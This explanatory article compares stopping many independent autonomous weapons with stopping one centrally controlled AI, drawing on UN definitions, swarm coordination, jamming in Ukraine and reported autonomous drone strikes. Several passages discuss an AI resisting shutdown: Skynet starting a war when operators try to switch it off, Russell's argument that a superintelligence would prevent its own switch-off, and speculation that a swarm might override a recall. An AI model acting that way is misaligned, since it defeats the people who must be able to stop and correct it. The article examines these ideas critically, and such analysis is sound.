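# Stopping autonomous weapons after launch: many independent machines compared with one centrally controlled AI

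## Autonomous weapons, control links and two ways of losing control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets on its own. A person usually decides beforehand what kind of target it may attack, but the weapon picks out the particular radar, ship or vehicle. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles and entered service with the US Navy in 1980. The international lawyer Sari (2026) describes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* how the Phalanx searches, tracks and fires with no operator input during the engagement.

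So far armed forces have mostly used weapons like the Phalanx against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning is letting weapons recognise more kinds of objects and work in more settings, and countries are already using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Some of these weapons stay in contact with an operator after launch, but nobody can call back the ones that don't.

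### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and booby-traps. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) does the drafting. Its *Rolling text* (December 2025) describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated" set of parts, including at least one weapon, that can identify a target, select it and engage (attack) it while no human operator intervenes in those tasks.

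That definition does not require artificial intelligence. A machine with sonar and a library of submarine noises can qualify. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) explains in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that software that only points out objects of interest to a human gunner does not make the gun autonomous.

The December text also keeps a weapon within the definition when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets, such as armoured vehicles of a certain type inside a certain valley. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the group's chair had put the word "identify" back beside "select and engage", and added the point about parameters to answer fears that the extra word would narrow the definition. If describing a target in advance counted as identifying it, hardly any weapon would be autonomous because, as Sari notes, the usual assumption is that these weapons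 do not define their own sets of targets. They match what their sensors pick up against a profile that people gave them.

The experts adopted a newer version by consensus on 4 September 2026, although states have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty and in November gave the group two more years of drafting, as reported in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The new wording covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by a human operating the system. Just before the adoption, the chair explained how the definition applies, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A weapon falls outside it if the people planning the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as one particular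 enemy formation. A weapon falls inside it if they name only a class of targets and the system works out which objects belong to that class. The definition depends on what the weapon is capable of, regardless of what its designers intended it for.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross had already called the characterisation "workable and principled" when it was still a draft. Sari is less satisfied with it, pointing out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that "operating together" is looser than the old "functionally integrated". One sensor may spot a possible target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and a launcher in a third place may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. On that reading, the characterisation could cover anything from a single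 small drone to a whole network of sensors, computers and missile batteries.

### One attack, from activation to strike

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a good example because it has the narrow task of finding and attacking radars. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that flies over an area until it finds a target.

Before launch, people choose the kind of target and the area, and satisfy themselves that an attack there would be lawful. In Sari's account, the weapon then flies to its assigned area and searches for radar emissions. It identifies any signal it detects by comparing it with a library of known hostile signatures. If the signal matches, the weapon selects its source as the target, though a weapon of this type may have to rank candidates if more than one qualifies. It then strikes without human confirmation.

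Before launch, a person can change any part of the attack or cancel it. Between launch and strike, a person could in principle still call off the search, reject a doubtful match or send the weapon after a different target, but each of these requires a working connection and enough time to use it. The Harpy needs no human confirmation after launch, so the last decision a person must make is to launch it.

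That person decides with less knowledge than somebody firing a rifle. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) explains that the surroundings trigger the weapon, so the user does not know at activation which target it will strike, when, or exactly where. It proposes three sorts of control to compensate. Commanders can limit the weapon itself, by restricting its target types, area or running time, or by adding a fail-safe mechanism. They can control the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon while it works and intervene where necessary, and only this third sort of control always needs contact during the attack.

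Military writers describe the same differences in terms of a loop, the cycle of detecting, deciding and shooting. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the American defence think tank CNAS, gives a real system as an example of each arrangement.

With a human *in* the loop, the machine does one task and then waits for a person before continuing. SAGE, the computer network that directed the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s, originally worked this way. It combined reports from radars around the country's edges, plotted the aircraft they detected, and showed operators which defences were close enough to intercept. The operators then gave the order to engage.

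With a human *on* the loop, the machine can go through the whole sequence by itself while a person watches and can override it. The Patriot air-defence system, which the US Army introduced in the 1980s, has an automatic mode for raids too large for operators to handle one missile at a time. Its crew can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the area.

With a human *out* of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after activation. The US Navy's CAPTOR, fielded in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep ocean floor. Its sonar filtered out surface ships and listened for Soviet submarines. In a war, it would have released the torpedo at any submarine it identified as hostile. CNAS rates the danger of a mistake as extremely low because there are no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines would have known which waters to avoid.

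A weapon can be autonomous even if its operators can still stop it. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, for example, meets the experts' definition of an autonomous weapon, yet its crew can stop it.

### Missiles, loitering munitions, mines and drones

Conversely, many weapons that nobody can recall are not autonomous. Some guided missiles, for example, fly to fixed coordinates, and others home in on the emissions of one particular radar. The seeker in the nose may correct the missile's aim, but a person has already chosen the target. CNAS distinguishes these missiles from autonomous weapons by the order of events. A human chooses the target before activating the missile, whereas a loitering munition like the Harpy selects its target after a human activates it.

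It is not always possible to tell from the hardware alone whether a weapon is autonomous. Sari observes that a missile starts to become autonomous if the crew widen its settings so that its seeker may lock on to any member of a class within some search area. An American anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, in service from the early 1980s, shows how this could happen. The crew fired it towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, it began a search pattern over all the water the ship could have reached since launch.

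The CBU-105 bomb, which American forces used in Iraq in 2003, is a harder case. It releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each can pick out and attack an armoured vehicle without human help. US policy nevertheless classes the bomb as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the group. Nobody can call back a submunition once it is falling, but it searches for targets only above that group.

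A landmine also acts with nobody present, and may do so long after the soldiers who laid it have left. It explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes near, and has no way to distinguish a tank from a tractor. Sari places mines outside the category because they do not select their targets, and the convention already has a separate protocol for them. The CAPTOR is harder to classify. The navy called it a mine, but it compared sounds before it fired, and CNAS counts it as autonomous.

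A remotely piloted drone can look much like a loitering munition from the ground, but a remote operator watches its camera picture, steers it and decides whether to fire. A draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) excludes such remote-controlled systems from its definition of autonomous weapons because a human keeps control throughout. If the connection is cut, nobody is choosing targets any more.

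### What a control link carries

The control link is the radio, satellite or cable connection through which an operator and a weapon exchange messages. It carries different information in each direction.

The operator sends commands to the weapon. Some are routine, such as a new course or a different area to search. Others permit or refuse a strike. The most important command here is recall, which makes a launched weapon break off its attack and return, divert or wait.

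The weapon sends reports to the operator. These can include its position, speed, remaining fuel or battery charge, any faults, its camera view and the objects its software has marked as possible targets. The weapon may also confirm that a command has arrived.

A control link carries reports from the weapon to the operator and commands from the operator to the weapon, and either direction can fail alone. An operator who stops receiving reports may still be able to send a recall, but will not know whether the weapon needs one or whether it obeyed. An operator who can no longer send commands can only watch. Even a working link is of little help if the weapon finds and strikes its target within a second or two.

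Designers do not always include a data link. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, to find mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid. It could fly out about 110 kilometres, search about 160 square kilometres and destroy anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. CNAS reports that defence leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if the weapon searched a wider area or for longer. A data link would have let an operator give the weapon further instructions, but it would also have cost more and given an enemy something new to attack.

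### Two fears and two films

People who worry about machines that nobody can stop tend to have one of two pictures in mind, and popular film has supplied both.

In the *Terminator* series, which began in 1984, the American military gives control of its weapons to Skynet, a computer network that becomes conscious. When its operators try to shut it down, Skynet starts a nuclear war and then directs an army of robots against the survivors. The more serious version of this fear concerns a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, that controls weapons and resists being switched off. The danger comes from a single controller that is cleverer than its opponents. The films don't always depict such central control, however. In the first, the robot that Skynet sends back in time continues its mission without any contact with Skynet. In the third, from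 2003, Skynet is software spread over countless ordinary computers, with no core that anyone could destroy.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. In it, palm-sized drones with cameras, face recognition and a small explosive charge kill politicians and students. A salesman boasts that the drones can also work as a team, but the lasting image is of cheap machines that each carry everything they need to find a victim. The drones aren't clever, but there are a great many of them, and no central AI like Skynet controls them, so there is no headquarters to bomb or computer to unplug.

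A central AI has, at least in principle, one off switch, while ten thousand independent drones would need ten thousand, so the drones often seem harder to stop. But a superintelligent AI might outwit the people trying to switch it off, which a drone could not do, and a drone can operate only until its battery runs out.

The answer also depends on what "stop" means. People can prevent an attack by not building the weapon or not launching it. They can interrupt an attack under way by sending a message or destroying the machine. The December text would have states make timely deactivation possible or build in a way for the weapon to disable itself. People can also stay away until the danger ends. Two weapons that can't be recalled may differ enormously in how long they stay dangerous. A small drone can be harmless within the hour because its battery is flat, whereas a landmine can remain dangerous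 for decades.

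## Central control, coordinated swarms and independent machines

The contrast between a centralised Skynet and the decentralised drones in *Slaughterbots* combines three separate questions: whether one controller makes the decisions during an attack or each machine makes its own, whether the machines exchange messages with one another, and whether a person can get a message to them.

How a group of weapons is controlled doesn't determine whether an operator can reach it with a stop order. Taxi drivers may each choose their own route and never speak to one another, yet a dispatcher can reach them all with one announcement. A submarine's crew obeys a single captain, but headquarters may be unable to contact the boat for long periods.

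The terms "decentralised" and "distributed" don't specify whether a human operator can communicate with the machines. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, report that specialists sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. Others use "distributed" for how a group shares out tasks and "decentralised" for how it coordinates. In that usage, a group can be both distributed and centralised if a single coordinator receives the orders and assigns the tasks.

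### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What decides during the attack | Messages between machines | Where a stop order has to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrally commanded fleet | One controller, human or machine | Only through the controller | At the controller |
| Leader with followers | The leader, or several leaders | Mostly from leader to followers | At each leader |
| Coordinated swarm | The machines jointly | Among neighbours or the whole group | At every machine, or at some that pass it on |
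| Independent machines | Each machine alone | None | Nowhere, because no message gets in |

A drone light show is a simple case of a centrally commanded fleet. Intel flew a then-record 1,218 drones in one at the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, an external computer commanded each drone, so none chose any part of its own path. In a military fleet, the controller may itself be one of the robots. It takes an order from a human operator and gives every other unit its task, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots who fly their own aircraft. An enemy who destroys that robot could cripple the fleet, so designers can program a line of succession. Command might pass to the robot with the lowest tail number, or to the one flying highest, if it can do the job.

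Followers may only keep formation on their leader, though a leader can also plan routes and assign tasks. Large groups may have several leaders, each with its own squad, and orders then take longer to travel down the layers. The leader can be a person. *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried* (Klare, 2024) describes the US Air Force's planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft as an uncrewed plane that will accompany a piloted F-35 fighter on missions that human commanders oversee.

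In a coordinated swarm, no single machine is in charge. The American military tested one in 2016, when three fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California. The Cipher Brief's *Swarming the Battlefield* says that a human operator picks the target for such a swarm and the drones work out among themselves how to crowd it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that air force planners at first asked for a flight plan for every drone, but the drones set their own paths in the air, so the planners had to consider a box of airspace instead.

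Independent machines receive no messages after launch, from people or from one another, so launching more of them does not create a swarm. An article in War on the Rocks makes the same distinction: "A deluge is not a swarm." News reports often blur the difference. In 2024, ten Ukrainian autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut. The international lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) calls them a swarm in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. They may have been one, but ten machines can each attack whatever they recognise in a chosen area without communicating.

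### How a swarm agrees on an action

A flock of birds has no leader. Each bird reacts to the few birds near it, and these reactions together produce the flock's movement. Engineers can give each machine a similar rule for responding to what it receives from its neighbours.

Suppose four drones, A, B, C and D, fly in a line, and each is in contact only with the drones next to it. A, B and C are heading due north, while D has turned 40 degrees to the east. The rule is that each drone repeatedly resets its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours'. After one round D has come back to 20 degrees and C has turned to about 13. After three rounds A has begun to turn as well, although it never had a message from D. Eventually all four settle on the same heading, 8 degrees east of north. (The plain average would be 10, but a drone at the end of the line has only one neighbour and so counts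 for less.)

Nobody chose the 8-degree turn, and the averaging that produced it can make a swarm hard to stop. If an operator had ordered D to turn 40 degrees and could reach no other drone, averaging would have reduced the turn to 8 degrees. A stop order therefore needs its own rule, under which every machine that receives it obeys at once and passes it on unchanged.

Machines can agree on a heading or speed by averaging, but they can't average two different jobs, so they can vote or hold an auction instead. The US Office of Naval Research, for example, has developed software called CARACaS that lets a group of patrol boats decide which of them should approach an unknown vessel while the others track it or continue patrolling. In an auction, each boat could calculate how much time and fuel it would need for the trip and send that figure to the others as a bid. Every boat would then pick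 the lowest bid from the same list, so they would all reach the same answer without an auctioneer. But if one boat doesn't receive the winning bid, two boats may set off.

Another method is to give all the machines the same scoring formula, called a utility function. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite a NATO publication's example of a swarm that watches for fast attack craft threatening a ship. The machines score the drawbacks and benefits of each possible action by how much it would reduce damage to the ship, then take the action with the highest score.

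Some swarms could coordinate without radio, as fish do by watching their neighbours and termites do by responding to changes that other termites have made to the nest. The defence analyst Scharre (2015) points out in *Commanding the Swarm* that jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise, has no effect on this kind of communication. But operators can't reach the machines by radio unless the machines also carry a receiver.

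Agreement without a central planner may take many rounds of messages, whereas a planner with a good connection to every unit can find an adequate plan sooner. The result is also hard to predict. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out a group's behaviour from the rules its members follow. Klare wonders whether a swarm might even override an instruction to return to base when it loses contact with its supervisors, although he has no example of one doing so.

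### Hard cases

An ordinary minefield is a set of independent machines, whether or not landmines count as autonomous weapons, because the mines neither send nor receive messages. A faulty autonomous weapon could produce something similar by accident. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, credits the researcher John Borrie with the idea of "accidental mining", in which armed machines that no longer respond to commands make an area dangerous even if they never fire.

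Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention a proposal for mobile mines that would detect other mines nearby and move to fill gaps. These mines would count as a swarm because they would coordinate. People might still be no more able to switch them off than older mines, since machines in contact with each other are not necessarily in contact with a person.

Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* reports that in one attack on oil installations by a wave of identical drones, each drone appears to have carried its own precise coordinates and flown hundreds of kilometres to them without communicating with the others. The drones did use satellite positioning, but that signal only lets a drone calculate where it is and can't carry an order to turn back. People made every important decision centrally before launch, and the drones then operated independently.

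Scharre warns that a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to be present in every other weapon of the same type, so a whole fleet may go wrong together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. He argues that thousands of soldiers, by contrast, would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an arrangement in which a person broadcasts a command to the whole swarm and each robot works out how to follow it. No robot is in charge of the others, but one stop order can halt the whole swarm if every robot receives it. A drone beyond the operator's range may still get the order if a neighbouring drone relays it.

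According to the same study, one order to an entire swarm takes effect sooner than an order that a robot controller must first turn into separate instructions for each unit. Operators have less influence over exactly how a sophisticated swarm carries out its task, but this matters less when the order is to stop. The study based these comparisons on analysis and interviews with experts, and had no combat record to draw on.

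An enemy may find a swarm very hard to stop even if its owner can stop it easily. Scharre notes that when a swarm has no central controller, an attacker can cripple or hijack some of the machines but not the whole swarm at once. He compares this with the Allied paratroopers who landed scattered across Normandy in 1944. The scattering wrecked the Allies' detailed plans, but it also left the Germans surrounded by small groups, with no single formation to attack.

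One AI running as thousands of copies can fit any of these three categories. If every copy takes orders from a master copy, they form a centrally commanded fleet. If the copies make decisions among themselves, they form a coordinated swarm. If they never communicate, they are independent machines, though they may still act in concert because identical programs with the same information tend to make the same choice. The copies are called "one AI" because they run the same software, regardless of how many computers someone would have to switch off to stop them.

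Central control can make a fleet harder for human operators to reach. If the controller is one of the fleet's own aircraft, their orders reach the fleet only through that aircraft. Jamming its connection to the operators would prevent them from recalling any of the aircraft, while the controller might continue to direct the others over short-range links. Destroying the controller would not stop the others if one of them then took over.

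A group of machines may also start a mission under human supervision and later lose contact with its supervisor. The Pentagon's CODE programme set out to develop teams of aircraft that propose actions to a human supervisor, who can approve or reject them. But the World Economic Forum's *What if* (2015) describes the aim as teams that could carry out every step of a strike when jamming had made contact with a commander impossible.

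### The argument for independent weapons being harder to stop

The case that independent weapons are harder to stop than a central AI has five premises:

1. No message can stop a machine that cannot receive messages.
2. War pushes armies towards such machines.
3. Limits that people set before launch do not replace recall.
4. Defenders must stop many machines one by one, so some get through.
5. People can switch off a central AI at one place.

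Independent weapons are therefore harder to stop.

This is a reconstruction. Various writers assert parts of it, but none of those discussed here puts forward the whole.

A message can't stop a machine that has no way of receiving it, and Scharre's example of the Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, shows why this matters in practice. An operator who learns that a Harpy has struck the wrong thing can refuse to launch any more, but may be unable to recall those already in the air, which can search for more than two and a half hours. The main doubt is how much follows from this, since a machine that can't receive messages can still be shot down or run out of fuel.

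In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, gives two reasons why militaries might favour such machines in war. Autonomous weapons don't depend on signals that an enemy can jam, and people can't manage large numbers of drones in battle. A security guard can watch 50 screens because almost nothing happens on them, while in combat everything moves and the enemy is trying to hide. Scharre also thinks armies might remove the human from the loop if they expected to have no communications at all. But a drone that can fight without a control link can still carry one, and commanders have their own reasons to want it.

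Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, a missile that users must aim at a known or likely radar. Before firing a HARM, they can consider whether that radar is among houses, which they can't do before launching a Harpy. If an autonomous weapon goes wrong, it may do damage until it runs out of ammunition. A Harpy could hit one wrong target at most, but a reusable drone with several missiles, which might stay up for 8 to 24 hours, could hit many.

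Tight limits on a weapon may leave little to recall. The HARM, for example, flies for only about four and a half minutes. Recall could also come too late. In July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, but as Castellanos-Jankiewicz recounts, it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Even an operator watching the flight might not have had time to prevent those deaths. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is out of contact, a court assigning blame can consider only what people entered before launch.

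The premise about numbers comes mainly from Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind *Slaughterbots*. He argues in the Future of Life Institute podcast that autonomy makes attacks scalable because, if no person has to supervise each one, an attacker with a thousand times as much hardware can do a thousand times as much. World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) treats this scalability, more than any superiority over human soldiers, as the weapons' main strategic effect. Russell expects mature autonomous weapons to be unstoppable, according to Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, but he also imagines defenders using an electromagnetic weapon or a cloud of their own drones. The main reason for doubt is that machines that don't communicate may still share a weakness. Defenders would then not have to stop them one at a time, and the chance of stopping every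 one would depend on how strongly their failures are correlated.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell describes "we can always just switch it off" as perhaps AI researchers' most frequent answer to worries about superintelligence. The mathematician Alan Turing had raised the possibility of turning off the power but did not put much faith in it. Russell rejects the idea, arguing that a superintelligent machine would already have foreseen the attempt and taken steps to prevent it, because it could not pursue its objective once it was off.

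The technology news site Synced (2017) warns that unsupervised robots built for long-range killing "can be very difficult to stop" once they start, but does not say there whether a central AI would be easier to stop. Scharre touches on the comparison in a footnote, writing that an AI with general intelligence might cope better with unfamiliar situations than today's brittle machines but would bring other, potentially more serious problems. For these he refers readers to *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

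The argument also changes who does the stopping. The side that uses a weapon decides whether to recall it or limit it before launch, while the people under attack have to shoot down drones one by one. Switching off a central AI at one place is easy only for somebody who can reach the switch, and in a war the people under attack usually can't.

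## Why weapons are built to work without a control link

The second premise of the argument is that war pushes armies towards machines that can't receive messages. Ukraine is the best place to test it, because both sides there fly enormous numbers of drones and jam each other's. *Defining Autonomy*, a brief by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the American think tank CSIS, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. In October 2025, Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles in its campaign against Ukrainian cities.

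Most of the small drones that hunt vehicles and soldiers near the front depend on a continuous link to a human operator. Bondar and Mande call this link the "tether" and describe it as the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. Their claim that every drone depends on it slightly overstates the case, because a basic Shahed flies to coordinates that people load before launch.

### Jamming, exposure, delay and too few operators

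Jamming works because radio signals weaken with distance. An operator's signal is faint by the time it reaches a drone several kilometres away, and a transmitter closer to the drone can drown it out. According to the Hoover Institution, most sophisticated drone operations rely on satellite links, whose low-power signals adversaries can also jam. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay by the retired American general David Petraeus and Flanagan, reposted by QOSHE, describes two forces bringing autonomous warfare to eastern Ukraine: electronic warfare that severs operators' links, and the ability of machines to carry out missions faster than people can.

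It is hard to say how many drones jamming brings down. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot steers through an on-board camera, failed to reach their targets. Their estimate covers every kind of failure, including pilots' mistakes, so jamming accounts for only part of it.

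Radio signals can also reveal the crew's position. A drone that sends back video transmits constantly, and so does the equipment that steers it. An enemy with suitable receivers can locate the source of the signals and shell the crew. A drone that flies without transmitting gives less warning, and its crew can leave as soon as they have launched it.

Delay is another reason to build weapons that work without a control link. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a camera picture takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to it and down to the operator, and the operator's command takes as long to go back. In that half-second, not counting the operator's reaction time, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 13 metres. Direct radio and low-orbit satellites are much quicker, but people are still too slow for some tasks, such as shooting down a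 missile.

The last reason is a shortage of operators. If every drone needs its own pilot, a force can fly only as many drones at once as it has pilots. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues that autonomous systems can keep constant pressure on an enemy, whereas tired human operators leave lulls in which the enemy can recover. Even an operator who only approves targets can fall behind. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes fighting in Ukraine with more targets than any operator can review.

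An army with any of these problems will want weapons that can carry on without an operator, but that is no reason to make them unable to receive a message. A drone can receive signals without transmitting, as a car radio does, so it can stay hidden and still accept a recall. A half-second delay may spoil a pilot's aim, but it hardly matters to someone calling off an hour-long search. And one person can broadcast a stop order to fifty drones without being able to fly them all at once.

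Jamming is different because it can also block the stop order. But jammers cover a limited area, so a drone with a receiver might get the order before it enters that area or after it leaves. The reasons for having no receiver at all are narrower, and much the same as for LOCAAS, the American weapon designed to hunt missile launchers. A receiver adds cost and weight, and an enemy may attack through it, perhaps by forging orders.

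### Other ways to beat jamming

Armies have other answers to jamming, and several of them leave a person able to abort the attack.

| Answer to jamming | Who picks the final target | Can an operator abort after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | The operator | Yes, unless the cable breaks |
| Jam-resistant radio | The operator | Yes, while the radio works |
| Automatic homing | The operator, shortly before impact | Only if a link survives and the design allows it |
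| On-board selection, with a receiver | The weapon, within limits people set | Only if a message gets through |
| On-board selection, no receiver | The weapon, within limits people set | No |

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass thread as it flies. Pictures and commands travel along the thread as light, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect, and the pilot can turn the drone away at the last moment. But the drone has to carry the reel, which limits its range and the weight of its warhead, and the thread can snag or snap. The thread also doesn't reduce the need for pilots, who are in short supply.

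Jam-resistant radios can hop rapidly between frequencies, concentrate their signal in one direction or pass it through a relay drone. They keep a person in control as long as they work, but the enemy keeps adapting its jammers. A drone can also lose its signal without jamming if it drops behind a hill or a building, which often happens just before it strikes.

Automatic homing covers that last stretch. The operator picks a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone completes the attack even if the picture disappears. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, reports that until now Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision on a large scale only in this way, after an operator had chosen the target. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, by craigssmith, describes earlier systems that could navigate themselves and continue under jamming,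 but only once a person had picked what to hit.

Homing is designed to make the control link unnecessary, so it may leave nobody able to abort the strike. But the strike usually comes within seconds of the last human decision, and the person who made that decision has seen the actual target. The Harpy, by contrast, can search for hours after its crew's last decision.

Homing also seems to work well. In an earlier CSIS report, from March 2025, Bondar estimated that drones that could steer themselves without a stable connection hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones under manual control. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs one or two self-steering drones for each hit, compared with almost seven manually controlled ones. If most of that gain comes from homing on a target that a person has chosen, jamming alone gives an army much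 less reason to let the drone choose the target.

Remote control is still the norm. According to itcanthink's *Automating the Kill Chain*, most combat robots in Ukraine are under full human control and are meant to keep the soldiers who operate them out of the line of fire.

### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded near the station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which names the victims, reports that the drone had failed to get round a building. A Norwegian news agency report, Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, says it crashed into a wall.

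The drone was a Molniya, a small winged aircraft, flying in a group of about six. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas that had struck the city. According to Meduza's summary, they found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the drones in the group had been transmitting radio signals. Inside the drones they found a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars.

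The data on a computer from one of the drones was not encrypted. The Ukrainian experts reported finding pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code that indicated which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. They inferred that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that as it approached, the software looked for something it recognised, such as a propane tank, and steered towards it.

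Outsiders have confirmed part of this account. Ukrainian officials showed *New York Times* reporters the wreckage of two of the drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. According to The Insider, the newspaper sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin. Nvidia denied selling the part in Russia but acknowledged that resellers offer it widely. According to Digi.no, Bondar told the newspaper that these computers were the best evidence of Russian experiments with AI.

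The rest of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war. Ukrainian specialists read the code, and the Ukrainian side reported the absence of radio signals. The published photographs do not show the drone that killed the three people. The presence of a Jetson Orin doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, since it is a general-purpose computer that could also run navigation software or home in on a target that a person had picked.

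The evidence that nobody could recall the drone is stronger than the evidence that it chose its own target. Radio silence would not have ruled out a recall, because a drone that transmits nothing might still receive messages. But a drone with no antenna for an operator's messages can't receive them, whatever its software does. The six drones were also independent, as far as anyone can tell. They flew together, but without radio they could have coordinated only by tracking one another visually, and nobody has reported that they did.

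It is less clear how much the drone decided for itself. People had chosen the petrol station, and the software apparently picked out a tank when it got there. That is a much smaller choice than a Harpy makes when it searches a whole area for radars. The tanks at a single petrol station are arguably a specific group of targets, which would put the drone outside the UN experts' definition but would not make the attack any less deadly.

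*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar more cautiously called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Serhii Minaiev, head of air defence in Zaporizhzhia, warned that within a few years everyone would be living in a *Terminator* film. The film *Slaughterbots* would be a closer comparison, because nothing appears to have been in charge of the group of drones.

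### The test near Bakhmut

The ten Ukrainian drones that Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls a swarm flew about two years before the Zaporizhzhia attack. The public learned of them on 10 June 2026, when *New Scientist* published an article that the Oxford Internet Institute lists as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a former professional gamer and games entrepreneur who now runs a Ukrainian drone company. He spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

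According to Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian team sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut in 2024 to attack whatever they found inside a set area. He called this "Terminator Mode" and said there was no video and "no connection to the drone at all". UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* adds that operators later flew ordinary piloted drones into the area to check the results and reported that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

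Nobody watched the attack as it happened, so the claim that these drones killed the soldiers is an inference from what the operators saw afterwards. On an active front, other weapons may have been firing at the same people. No outside investigator is known to have examined the drones, their software or the site, and Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in being believed. According to UNITED24 Media, his statements are still the only evidence that soldiers have died in this way. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the story as a manufacturer's claim, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualifies it with "if true".

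It is also unclear whether the drones had no receiver or had one that was switched off. UNITED24 Media describes them as programmed before launch, while craigssmith writes that they were switched to autonomous mode after launch and had no connection from then on. If craigssmith is right, somebody could have stopped the drones before the switch.

AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. His next project is a battery of 64 interceptor drones, which, according to Small Wars Journal, does need people, but only at the last step and only "for now". Even that step could become a bottleneck. If one person took ten seconds over each approval, 64 approvals would take more than ten minutes, which is far too long against a wave of incoming drones.

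### Trials on both sides

Ukraine believes the July strike was part of a longer series. Its officials say Russia was testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026, and Ukrainians had found similar wreckage before the petrol station attack, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. In August, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported finding a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The find suggests the missile may process images on board, but not that it selects its own targets.

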